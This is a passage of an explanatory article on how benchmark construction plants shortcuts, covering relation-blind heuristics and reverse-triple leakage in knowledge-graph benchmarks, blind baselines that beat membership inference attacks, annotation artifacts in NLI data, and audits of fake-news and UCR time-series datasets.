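# How the construction of a benchmark can plant shortcuts that solve it without the task being learned

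## What a planted shortcut is, and the knowledge-graph task used as the main example

A planted shortcut is a signal, introduced by the way a machine-learning benchmark was built, that lets a model find right answers without the ability being tested. A clear example comes from knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". In *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024) ranked answers to questions about missing facts by a score that measures only how closely two things are connected in the graph, ignoring the kind of fact each connection represents. On one benchmark for relational reasoning, this score ranked the right answer in the top ten for 77.1% of the questions, compared with 82.6% for the best trained model they listed.

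*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which together represent a task or a set of abilities and give a community of researchers a common way to compare methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) builds on this definition and adds that datasets define the task "extensionally", by listing cases of it. For example, a reading-comprehension benchmark contains texts, questions and answers that somebody expected to require comprehension, but it doesn't define comprehension. Any rule that gives the right answers on those examples gets full marks.

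A benchmark contains a planted shortcut if a step of its construction procedure creates or strengthens a signal that predicts the right answer, and a heuristic can use that signal without the ability under test. The construction procedure is every step from raw data to finished benchmark: collecting examples, sampling from them, splitting them into training and test parts, and generating wrong answers where the raw data hold only right ones. A heuristic is a simple fixed rule or score for answering the test questions, such as "pick the nearest entity". "Planted" refers only to the signal's origin, since the builders usually didn't know it was there.

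### A working test

To call something a planted shortcut, one needs evidence for two claims:

1. A rule that lacks some of the information the task requires still scores well above chance.
2. The construction procedure created the signal behind that score, or made it stronger than it is in the raw data.

A model or rule of the kind in the first claim is a partial-input baseline. Its score is meaningful only if the missing information matters. In a knowledge graph, the relation matters because "Where was Marie Curie born?" and "What did Marie Curie study?" concern the same person but have different answers. A baseline that doesn't use the relation returns the same list for both questions, so a high average over thousands of questions needs explaining. Shomer and colleagues traced the high average they found to the way builders had cut the test graphs out of larger ones, which is the second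 claim.

The test works outside graphs too. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles and found that a classifier given only each article's subject label reached an F1 score of 1.000. (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.) The real articles came from a single newswire and the fake ones from other outlets, and the two groups shared no subject labels.

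The first claim alone is not enough. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, has three language models answer each item from the options without the question. A model can succeed because the wrong options look careless, or because it knows enough to guess the question. In ordinary testing, accuracy is much higher on items that models can answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on items that the toolkit classes as shortcuts.

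Memorised test answers are one of several other defects that resemble planted shortcuts. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names two conditions for a benchmark score to indicate wider ability: the model must not have trained on the benchmark data, and it must have learned the intended concepts. A model that only recalls old test items will fail on new ones, but it can still solve them with a planted shortcut if the builders make them by the same procedure, because the new items carry the same signal.

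Wrong labels are also different from planted shortcuts, although the construction procedure can cause both. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a document collection that lawyers first assembled for litigation, and attributes its label errors to non-specialists who tagged the documents later. Such errors mark correct answers as wrong, which lowers the score of a system that has learned the task. They give no steady advantage to a system that hasn't learned it, unless they follow a pattern that a rule can capture.

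A planted shortcut is hardest to distinguish from a regularity that also holds in real use. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier that detects grass will do fairly well on most photographs of cows, in the benchmark and elsewhere, but will fail on a cow at the beach. That is a weakness of the classifier, not a shortcut planted by the benchmark's builder. If the builder had collected cow pictures only by searching for "pasture", however, the cue would be stronger in the benchmark than in the world, and the construction would have planted a shortcut. The difference is one of degree, and judging it requires comparing the benchmark with the raw data.

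### How the idea relates to shortcut learning

The cow example comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought many scattered findings under one name. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. One illustration is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions, so it classifies new pictures with the same layout almost perfectly but does no better than guessing when the shapes change places.

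At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind can't tell these rules apart. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same point about the usual practice of holding out a random 20% of the data for testing. A shortcut in the data is equally present in the training and test sets, so the held-out score looks good.

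Geirhos and colleagues distinguish "shortcut opportunities" in the data from the way a model combines features into a decision. Planted shortcuts are only some of these opportunities, since many others arise from natural relationships, such as that between cows and grass. The study of planted shortcuts therefore concerns what dataset builders do, rather than the model behaviour that "shortcut learning" describes. The later *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) comes closer to this focus by making a shortcut's origin part of the definition. There is still no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which proposes its own. Under that definition, one feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies more on the first when the two point to different answers.

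Definitions like that one need a trained model to examine, but anyone can apply the two-part test before training anything, by running a heuristic on the benchmark. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes how language-processing researchers did something close to this in 2018. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and classifiers could recover the label from the second sentence alone. A successful heuristic shows that a high score is possible without the ability, but not that a particular trained model got its score that way. Geirhos and colleagues give much the same caution alongside their own advice to try simple baselines.

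### Knowledge graphs and their missing facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples. Each triple has a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, and is often written with the relation first, as in capital(france, paris). One can draw the entities as dots and the triples as labelled arrows between them. Even very large graphs leave out many true facts, and knowledge-graph completion is the task of finding them. A system does this by ranking candidate entities as answers to a query with one entity missing, such as capital(france, ?).

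To test a system, benchmark builders hold out some true triples. Each held-out triple yields two queries, one with the tail missing and one with the head missing. FB15k-237, a widely used benchmark drawn from the public fact collection Freebase, has 14,541 entities and 237 relations. Its 20,466 test triples yield 40,932 queries.

The raw data contain no false triples. A triple missing from the graph may be false, or it may be true but unrecorded. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) gives this as part of the reason the field scores systems on rankings and not on plain accuracy. The right answer is ranked against wrong answers, known as negatives, which are other entities put in its place.

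In the transductive setting, every entity in the test triples also appears in the training graph. In the inductive setting, the system trains on one graph and answers queries about another, the inference graph, whose entities are all new. In some versions, some or all of the relations are also new. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) illustrates the difference with two rules. "A film has the same genre as its prequel" mentions no particular film, so it applies to any graph with those relations. "A person born in Amsterdam has Dutch nationality" is useless in a graph without Amsterdam. Inductive benchmarks should therefore reward general relational knowledge like the first rule.

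The practical motive is that real graphs grow. In *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion*, Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues (2026) mention new users of a social network, new products in a shop and new proteins in a biomedical graph. They add that a new product will probably belong to an existing category, so a graph in which every entity is new does not resemble these applications. Benchmark builders create that condition artificially by taking a transductive benchmark, the parent dataset, and sampling two graphs from it that share no entities. According to Shomer and colleagues, all the inductive benchmarks that existed when they wrote were sampled from a parent dataset.

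### From ranks to scores

For each query, the system scores every candidate, and the right answer's rank is its position in the sorted list. Some of the other candidates may also be right. Suppose the graph already records that Maria is the mother of Anna, and the held-out fact is that Maria is the mother of Ben. A system that ranks Anna first and Ben second has made no mistake. Filtered ranking deletes the other known true answers from the list, which moves Ben up to rank 1. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced the filter, which raised the share of right answers in the first ten from 34.9% to 47.1% for the paper's own model on an early Freebase benchmark.

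Two summary scores dominate the literature. With n queries and ranks r₁ to rₙ:

- Hits@k = (number of queries with rank ≤ k) / n
- MRR, the mean reciprocal rank = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n

If the right answers to three queries rank 1, 4 and 20, two of the three are in the top 10, so Hits@10 is 2/3, or about 66.7%. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.25 and 0.05, which add up to 1.3, so MRR is 1.3/3, or about 0.433. MRR depends mostly on the very top ranks. It drops only to 0.417 if the last answer falls from rank 20 to rank 2,000, but to 0.267 if the first answer instead falls from rank 1 to rank 2. Hits@10 stays the same in both cases.

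Evaluation requires a method for ranking candidates with tied scores. *GLIDR* (2025), which describes a system that learns logical rules over graphs, notes that the choice of method can change results considerably. This matters for crude heuristics, which often give many candidates the same score. A heuristic that gives every candidate the same score has a Hits@10 of 100% if ties count in its favour. The rank formula that Shomer and colleagues give counts ties against the system.

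### What chance alone would score

A random ordering of N candidates puts the right answer in the first k with probability k/N. With 50 candidates, random Hits@10 is 10/50, or 20%. With all 14,541 entities of FB15k-237, it is 10/14,541, or about 0.07%. The chance level of MRR is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N, which Hoyt and colleagues approximate as ln N/(N − 1).

| Candidates | Random Hits@10 | Random MRR |
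|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0.090 |
| 1,093 | 0.9% | 0.007 |
| 14,541 | 0.07% | 0.0007 |

The first row reflects real practice. Most early work on inductive completion ranked the right answer within a random sample of 50, which also rewards a model for merely recognising what type of entity fits, and some new work still uses small samples. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) ranks each right answer against 50 random negatives, which makes 51 candidates and a chance level of 19.6%. It averages the results over five draws, which reduces the random variation but doesn't change the chance level.

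Hoyt and colleagues propose subtracting the chance level from the score, then dividing the result by 1 minus the chance level, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. With this correction, a Hits@10 of 60% becomes 0.50 with 50 candidates and stays at almost exactly 0.60 with 14,541. The correction can reverse a comparison. By raw MRR, the model TuckER did better on Nations, a toy graph of 14 entities, than on WN18RR, a graph of word meanings with about 40,000 entities, but after the correction it did better on WN18RR.

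A score can be far above chance, the lower reference point for the first part of the test, and still be harmless. Bordes and colleagues ran a version of their model with the relations switched off. On the early Freebase benchmark, it reached a filtered Hits@10 of 6.3%, roughly ninety times the chance level, while the full model reached 47.1%. Entities that are close together in a graph of facts tend to have something to do with each other, so a modest score is expected even without the relations. By contrast, on the smallest inductive benchmark cut from FB15k-237, which has an inference graph of 1,093 entities (the middle row of the table), the relation-blind score of Shomer and colleagues was 41.2%, against 60.7% for the best supervised model. Trained models have since improved, and *Knowledge Reasoning Language Model* (2025) reports a best result of 70.8%, but a rule with no access to the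 relations still gets more than half of that.

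## Collecting examples: when each class comes from a different source or writing process

Often no single source contains examples of every class, so a benchmark builder takes each class from wherever it is easiest to find. The fake-news corpus described above has this structure. If the label determines where an example comes from, any trace of its origin, such as a date, a file ending or a house style, reveals the label. Collecting more examples from the same sources doesn't help. As Verma argues, no publisher in the corpus has both true and false articles, so a rule based on the publisher fits the data as well as a rule based on falsehood, and training will favour whichever is easier to learn.

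### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Researchers have documented this problem most thoroughly in membership inference, the task of deciding whether a text was part of a model's training data. Texts that were in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. People want to use membership inference to find copyrighted books in training sets, check whether a test was in a model's training data, or verify that a model has "unlearned" data. The methods are called attacks because the field grew out of privacy research. A typical attack measures how well the model predicts a text word by word, on the theory that models predict their training data unusually well.

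A sound evaluation of a membership inference attack would set aside a random part of the data before training, then test whether the attack can tell the two parts apart. Developers of large language models rarely publish such a held-out part, and many don't disclose their data at all, so researchers have assembled members and non-members after training. WikiMIA, a widely used set, takes Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. The labels are probably right for any model trained between those dates, but the two groups of pages also describe different years.

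*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme hypothetical example in which someone adds the same opening phrase to every training document and to no other text. A program that only looked for the phrase would identify the training documents almost perfectly, even if the model had retained nothing from its training.

### Attacks that never look at a model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members in eight published datasets without querying any model. They call such attacks blind, and they used three simple techniques:

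- **Date detection** extracts every date in a text and predicts "member" if all of them fall before a threshold, since texts seldom mention specific future dates.
- **Bag-of-words classification** counts the words in each text, ignores their order, and trains a simple classifier on 80% of the examples. The other 20% serve as the test, so memorising particular texts doesn't help.
- **Rare-word selection** looks for words and short phrases that are common among members and rare among non-members. It picks the phrase with the best ratio between the two shares, then the next best, and so on. A new text counts as a member if it contains any of the chosen phrases.

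The results use two measures. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging a set share of non-members, such as 5%. At that setting, random guessing would identify 5% of members. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

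| Dataset | Members / non-members | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pages from before 2017 / from 2023 on | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books memorised by GPT-3 / books first published from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Articles from before March 2020 / after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
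| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 / from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | All papers before March 2023 / March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against one month | February 2023 / March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions / captions translated into English | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
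| Gutenberg | Books added to the site before February 2019 / later | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, date detection alone identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack with access to a model. The blind attacks did better on all eight datasets, though by less than one percentage point on three of them. Even a near-tie is damaging, because an attack's score is evidence about the model only if it beats what can be achieved from the texts alone.

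Some of the comparisons in the table are inexact. Das and colleagues had to rebuild the Gutenberg set and the last two arXiv sets from published descriptions, so the two scores in each of those rows come from different samples. On BookMIA, the classifier succeeded partly by recognising individual authors. When no author appeared in both its training and test data, its AUC fell to 0.803, which is below the best real attack's score but far above chance.

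Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently ran much the same check and listed the words their classifier relied on. For WikiMIA, these were mostly years. For BookMIA, they included the fragments "didn" and "wasn", because one group of books tended to use "didn't" where the other used "did not". A set of paper abstracts contained few dates, but the classifier still reached an AUC of 0.60 using words such as "training" and "github", because research topics had changed over time.

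### Why closer dates and better matching left signals behind

Bringing the two collection dates closer together can still leave a shortcut. The first of the one-month arXiv sets takes its non-members from the month right after the model's cutoff but its members from all earlier years, so old papers are easy to spot. Das and colleagues guessed "member" whenever a paper cited only work from before 2022, and caught 10.6% of members with no false positives.

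Meeus and colleagues also narrowed the members to the last month before the cutoff. Their bag-of-words AUC was then 0.534, compared with 0.69 for an earlier arXiv set with a wider gap, so most of the difference between members and non-members was gone. But the non-members came from March 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and papers for a large computer-vision conference were due. Das and colleagues found that March papers were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting label used for that conference, so these terms identify non-members. The terms that identify members, such as "speaker-dependent", are weaker signals, but they were enough to reach the 2.7% in the table. The best real attack reached only 2.5%, so its score can't show that it found anything in the model. The narrow window also requires a known cutoff date and a source with plenty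 of new material each month, and the result applies only to papers from around that date.

LAION-MI shows what can go wrong with careful matching. LAION is a public collection of captioned images used to train image models. LAION-MI takes its non-members from a sister collection with captions in other languages, machine-translates the captions into English, and applies the same image-quality filter. It then trains a classifier to separate members from non-members and keeps a subset on which the classifier does badly.

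That procedure makes the groups alike on average, but unusual examples can still reveal which group they came from. Real English captions occasionally contain a Cyrillic letter or a non-breaking space, whereas the translation program hardly ever produced Cyrillic letters and could not produce non-breaking spaces. Non-breaking spaces appear in 0.30% of member captions and in practically no non-member captions. A rule that flags only captions with non-breaking spaces has an AUC of (1 + 0.003 − 0)/2, or 0.5015, which is too close to the 0.5 of random guessing for an average-case check to detect, yet almost all the captions it flags are members. By combining many such character sequences, Das and colleagues reached a true-positive rate of 8.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

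This may explain an apparent disagreement with *FiMMIA* (2025), which reports that LAION-MI is mostly free of such differences while most newer text and image benchmarks have severe ones. *FiMMIA* checks for differences by training shallow classifiers on general features, such as histograms of image texture, which may not capture a rare character in a caption.

The Gutenberg set instead matches members and non-members by publication date, using only books published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, had put the members online before February 2019 and the non-members later. In between, the site changed the text that it adds to the front of each book. For example, the ending of a web link changed from ".htm" to ".html". Rare-word selection on the first 1,000 characters used such details to catch 55.1% of members at 1% false positives, and it still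 caught 16.6% without any formatting information. Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book and still got an AUC of 0.889, partly because the books digitised later contained fewer racial slurs.

### Whether the real attacks relied on these differences

A successful blind attack doesn't prove that the published attacks, which do query the model, got their scores in the same way. ICLR Blogposts' *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper* describes an experiment that addresses this directly for one attack, which won a best-paper award at a language-processing conference. Its inventors had tested it on patents from before and after a cutoff.

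On a random split of Wikipedia text, the attack's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.60 for three open models, compared with 0.7 and higher in the original paper. The experimenters then tested it on an older and a newer group of texts. The models had trained on neither group, so there was no membership to detect, but the attack still separated them with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.69. The simplest attack, which uses only the model's prediction error, did about the same. Language models evidently predict older and newer text differently even when both are new to them, and the attacks detect that difference.

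Meeus and colleagues tested eleven attacks on the Pile, a public text collection with a randomly chosen held-out part. All of them had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54 on every type of text tested. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, concludes that reported scores for language models are largely an artefact of how researchers built the two sets.

### How newer evaluations obtain comparable groups

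Recent work mostly finds an existing random split or creates one. Wang and colleagues rely on the fact that developers shuffle the training data, so the texts a model processes before and after any given moment should differ only by chance. For Pythia, a family of open language models, they used the version saved at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. Texts from before that step are members, and texts scheduled for later are non-members. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected for a random split, and none of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The method requires public training data, saved intermediate versions and the exact training order, which most developers don't release.

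In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their own models to control which texts were members of the training data. They collected book passages, biographies and test questions, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the inserted texts, to keep the counts accurate. The texts assigned to appear zero times are non-members that differ from the members only by chance, and the other levels show how memorisation grows with repetition.

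Meeus and colleagues report a similar test on CroissantLLM, a model for which researchers had inserted artificial "trap" sentences into the training data. The best attack had an AUC of 0.54 for sentences repeated 10 times and 0.70 for those repeated 1,000 times. Membership can therefore have a detectable effect on a model, but these sentences were deliberately unusual, and ordinary text that occurs once is much harder to detect.

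The weak results may also be due to weak attacks. Wang and colleagues note that the attacks in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) succeed even on text from the main training phase, but require training many additional models for comparison, which was too expensive for them to repeat.

### Writers who knew the label

Classes can also differ because their examples were written to different instructions. The best-known case, from 2018, involves natural language inference, the task mentioned above of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the classes entailment, neutral and contradiction.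 The workers knew the label before they wrote, so the way they carried out each instruction became a feature of the class.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common class. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers more genres, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with a baseline of about 35%.

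To find the cues, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

The value is positive if a word occurs in a class more often than it would if the two were unrelated. The highest-ranking words suggest how the workers went about the job:

- For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach.
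- For neutral sentences, they added details that the caption didn't settle, with words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because".
- For contradiction, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or made a person who was doing something be "sleeping". "Cat" also ranked high, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

None of these words is very frequent, so the 67% comes from many small habits. Length was another cue, as neutral sentences had a median of nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed sentences had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written some entailed sentences by deleting words from the caption, since 8.8% of entailed sentences use only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of sentences in the other two classes.

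Some of the writers' habits may have come from their instructions. For the sentence "Two dogs are running through a field", the guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment and a sentence ending with "to catch a stick" as an example of neutral. General nouns like "animals" became typical of entailment, and purpose clauses became typical of neutral sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. The gap suggests this, but the hard items may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is still about twice chance. The evidence is stronger that a large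 part of the benchmark didn't require reading the first sentence.

### Articles from different newsrooms

The subject label that gives away every answer in the fake-news corpus is easy to delete, but Verma's audit found two other defects. The name of the news agency Reuters appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training set. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 score of a simple classifier that used just the text only from 0.994 to 0.981.

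Verma then used a small-sample probe, training the same classifier on only 543 articles, or 2% of the training data. It still reached an F1 score of 0.933. The signal is therefore easy to learn, which is suspicious in a task that should require checking facts, though some legitimate tasks are easy too. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words still left a score of 0.926. The strongest indicators of real news included "said" and the names of weekdays, and those of fake news included "video" and "getty", from photo credits. These words reflect how each kind of newsroom writes and publishes, and a benchmark builder can't remove a whole writing style by deleting words.

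Using a more capable model did not solve the problem. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did slightly better than the best simple classifier on the ordinary test. But when Verma trained and tested on different subject categories, and adjusted for the share of fake articles, DistilBERT's F1 score fell to 0.689, while the simple classifier's fell only to 0.943. Splitting by date hardly affected either model, because the publishers' styles didn't change much over the period.

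Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. The AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than always answering "real". The change in length may explain some of this failure, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles about 415. Even so, models that had learned to recognise false claims would probably have done better.

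### Labels that record where a recording came from

Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, audited all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series such as heart recordings or electricity use. They traced each dataset to the study that produced it, with language-model agents drafting and cross-checking the records and the authors deciding disputed cases. They found that 52 datasets don't pose a real prediction problem, for four reasons, with five datasets counted twice:

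| Problem | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The label is a circumstance of the recording | 13 | On which of two dates, five days apart, was this heartbeat recorded? |
| The label is the identity of the source | 14 | Which of 52 pigs produced this airway-pressure trace? |
| The archive replaced the original question or made up its own | 13 | Is this the electricity use of a whole house or of two appliances? |
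| Method developers staged or simulated the data | 17 | Which of two shapes is hidden in this noise? |

The pig recordings come from a study of whether such measurements can reveal internal bleeding. Each recording is labelled by the pig it came from, whereas in the fake-news corpus an article's origin is only a proxy for its label. A classifier that recognises individual pigs is therefore doing the dataset's task correctly. The mistake is to count its score as evidence that it can analyse medical signals.

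Other datasets are closer to a planted shortcut in the strict sense. One is named for a contrast between old and young people, but its two classes were recorded in 2003 and 2018, so any difference in equipment or set-up would also separate them. Another asks for the sex of the person making a hand movement but includes only five people, so a classifier could answer correctly by recognising each person, without learning how the movements differ by sex. Swelam and colleagues examined where the labels came from and didn't run a heuristic on each dataset, so they have shown that a shortcut is possible in these cases, but not how high it would score.

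The audit also found that the test data in 41 datasets were not independent of the training data, because identical series or recordings from the same source appeared in both sets in a way that undermined the test. For another 65, the available records were not enough to tell. The authors say the archive can still be useful for comparing algorithms, but only 38 of its 128 datasets contain measurements over time with a real prediction task, and about a quarter of those have a leaking split.

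### What a builder can do

The most direct solution is to take all classes from one source. For fake news, Verma suggests using retracted or corrected articles alongside sound ones from the same outlet. The original pig study compared recordings from before and during bleeding, so identifying the pig doesn't show whether it was bleeding. A shared source is not enough when people write the examples, because they know which class they are writing for. Gururangan and colleagues propose varying the instructions and using a baseline system to flag overused strategies during the writing.

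All classes must also go through the same processing. The Pythia developers trained some models on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, but left the held-out part unchanged. A later benchmark, MIMIR, tried to fix this by removing held-out texts that overlapped with the training data. Wang and colleagues explain why this also makes the two parts differ. Suppose a rare document exists in two copies. If both are in the training part, deduplication removes one, but if both are in the held-out part, both remain, because MIMIR compares held-out texts only with the training data.

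On the unfiltered random split, Meeus and colleagues' word-based classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55. After they removed held-out texts that shared more than 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC rose to 0.73 for scientific papers and 0.86 for computer code. A looser filter raised it little except for code. Without any filter, though, the line between training and held-out text is less clear, since on average 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also occur in the training data. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it at random avoids both problems.

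Randomly assigning labels before collection, as in *Hubble*, gives the strongest guarantee against shortcuts, because it also balances properties that nobody thought to measure. It works only for labels the builder can assign. For example, an experimenter can randomly choose which texts go into a training set, but not which news articles are true.

The remaining option is to match the classes after collecting them, as *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does for OLMo 2, a language model with public training data. Its non-members share less than 20% of their 13-word sequences with that data. A search algorithm then selected an equally large group of members with similar word frequencies, total length and, where available, dates. Where the developers had filtered texts by quality, the non-members came from just below the threshold and the members from just above it. A blind word-based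 classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, which is chance level, while the best attacks reached 0.68. In a deliberately mismatched version of the benchmark, the attacks' AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

Matching covers only the properties the builder chose to match. In *OLMo-Detect*, the overlap filter applies only to non-members, so widely repeated passages such as licence texts could remain among the members. Such passages are easy for a model to predict, and a classifier that only counts single words might not detect them, so it is uncertain how much of the 0.68 reflects membership. Meeus and colleagues stress that a blind classifier gives only a lower limit on the difference between two groups, since a better one might find more.

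*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the whole attack on a second model that trained on entirely different data. Any success there must come from differences between the member and non-member groups, so only the additional accuracy on the real target counts as evidence of membership. This control works even if researchers can't list the properties that differ between the groups.

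## Splitting at random: when training facts restate test facts

Benchmark builders usually split their examples into training and test sets at random. A random split makes the two sets alike on average, which is why the sounder membership tests described above depend on one. But it assigns each example separately, so it can put two versions of the same fact in different sets. For example, WordNet, a database of English word meanings, records "feline" as a hypernym (a more general term) of "cat" and "cat" as a hyponym (a more specific term) of "feline". The triples hypernym(cat, feline) and hyponym(feline, cat) therefore express the same fact. If the first is in the training set, a system can answer the test query hyponym(feline, ?) by reversing it.

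Holding out fewer triples for testing makes the problem worse. If every triple has a reverse partner and the builder puts a share p of all triples in the training set, the probability that a test triple's partner is in the training set is about p. In WN18, a benchmark of 151,442 triples from WordNet, p is 93.4%. The training set contains the reverse of 4,658 of the 5,000 test triples, or 93.2%, so nearly every triple must belong to a pair.

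### How a simple rule matched the trained models

WN18 and FB15k both date from 2013. FB15k is the early Freebase benchmark on which Bordes and colleagues tested their model, and it has 592,213 triples, 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. For several years, most new methods for knowledge-graph completion reported results on both datasets. Toutanova and Chen showed in *Observed Versus Latent Features for Knowledge Base and Text Inference* (2015) that a simple model based on directly observable features did surprisingly well on both. They also noticed the reverse triples and derived a harder dataset from FB15k.

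Many researchers went on using the old benchmarks, perhaps because nobody had measured how much the reverse triples mattered. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, did so with a rule they called the inverse model. For each pair of relations r₁ and r₂, it checks how often a training triple r₁(a, b) occurs together with r₂(b, a). Even perfect reverses won't always match within the training set, since the split has moved some of the partners elsewhere. The rule therefore accepts a pair if the match rate is at least

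0.99 − (validation share + test share),

which works out at about 0.92 for WN18 and 0.81 for FB15k. To answer a test query, the rule looks for reverse matches and puts them at the top of the ranking in random order. If there are none, it gives the right answer a random rank.

The inverse model ranked the right answer first for 95.3% of WN18 queries, compared with 93.9% for the best trained model that Dettmers and colleagues listed. On FB15k, it reached 65.8%, compared with 69.2% for the best trained model. Its Hits@10 on FB15k was 66.0%, almost the same as its Hits@1, because it either ranks the right answer first or has no basis for ranking it. Trained models reached Hits@10 scores of up to 85.4%, so they had learned something besides reversing relations.

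In *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020) found that 70.3% of FB15k's test triples had their reverse in the training set. They identified these using Freebase's records of which relations were reverses of each other, such as the one from a film to its director and the one from a director to the film. They also tested a simple rule that treats two relations as linked if more than 80% of their entity pairs match. The rule reached a Hits@1 of 71.6% on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18, while the best embedding models in their experiments reached 73.8% and 94.6%.

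An embedding model represents each entity and relation by a list of numbers and computes a triple's score from them. Bordes and colleagues' model, TransE, shows how such a model can absorb the reversal rule. It adjusts its vectors so that, for a true triple,

head + relation ≈ tail.

Rearranging gives tail − relation ≈ head. If the vector for "hyponym" is the negative of the vector for "hypernym", then whenever a training triple fits, its reverse fits too. The model needs to learn this negation only once per pair of relations, and it then applies to thousands of test triples.

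Reverse pairs were already in the raw data, but the random split turned them into a shortcut. Freebase stored each new fact as two reverse triples at the same time, so nobody would need to predict one from the other. A test that allows this has leakage, which means it provides information that would not be available in real use. Akrami and colleagues object to pairs that always enter the graph together, but they accept that some related facts arrive separately and are worth predicting from each other.

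They also have evidence that the trained models benefited. ConvE, the model that Dettmers and colleagues introduced alongside their rule, had a Hits@1 of 64.3% on FB15k's redundant relations and 37.3% on those without redundancy. Of the test triples on which the newer model ComplEx beat TransE by this measure, 95% had a reverse or duplicate in the training set, compared with at most 78% of all test triples. ComplEx's advantage was therefore concentrated where the training set already contained the answer in another form.

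### Duplicate relations and complete grids

Two relations can also repeat each other in the same direction. Many of FB15k's duplicates come from the way Freebase stored facts with more than two participants. For an award nomination, for example, an extra node connected the award, the nominee and the film. Freebase often also joined two of the node's connections into one relation that linked two participants directly. FB15k contains these joined relations without the extra nodes, and about two-thirds of its triples use them.

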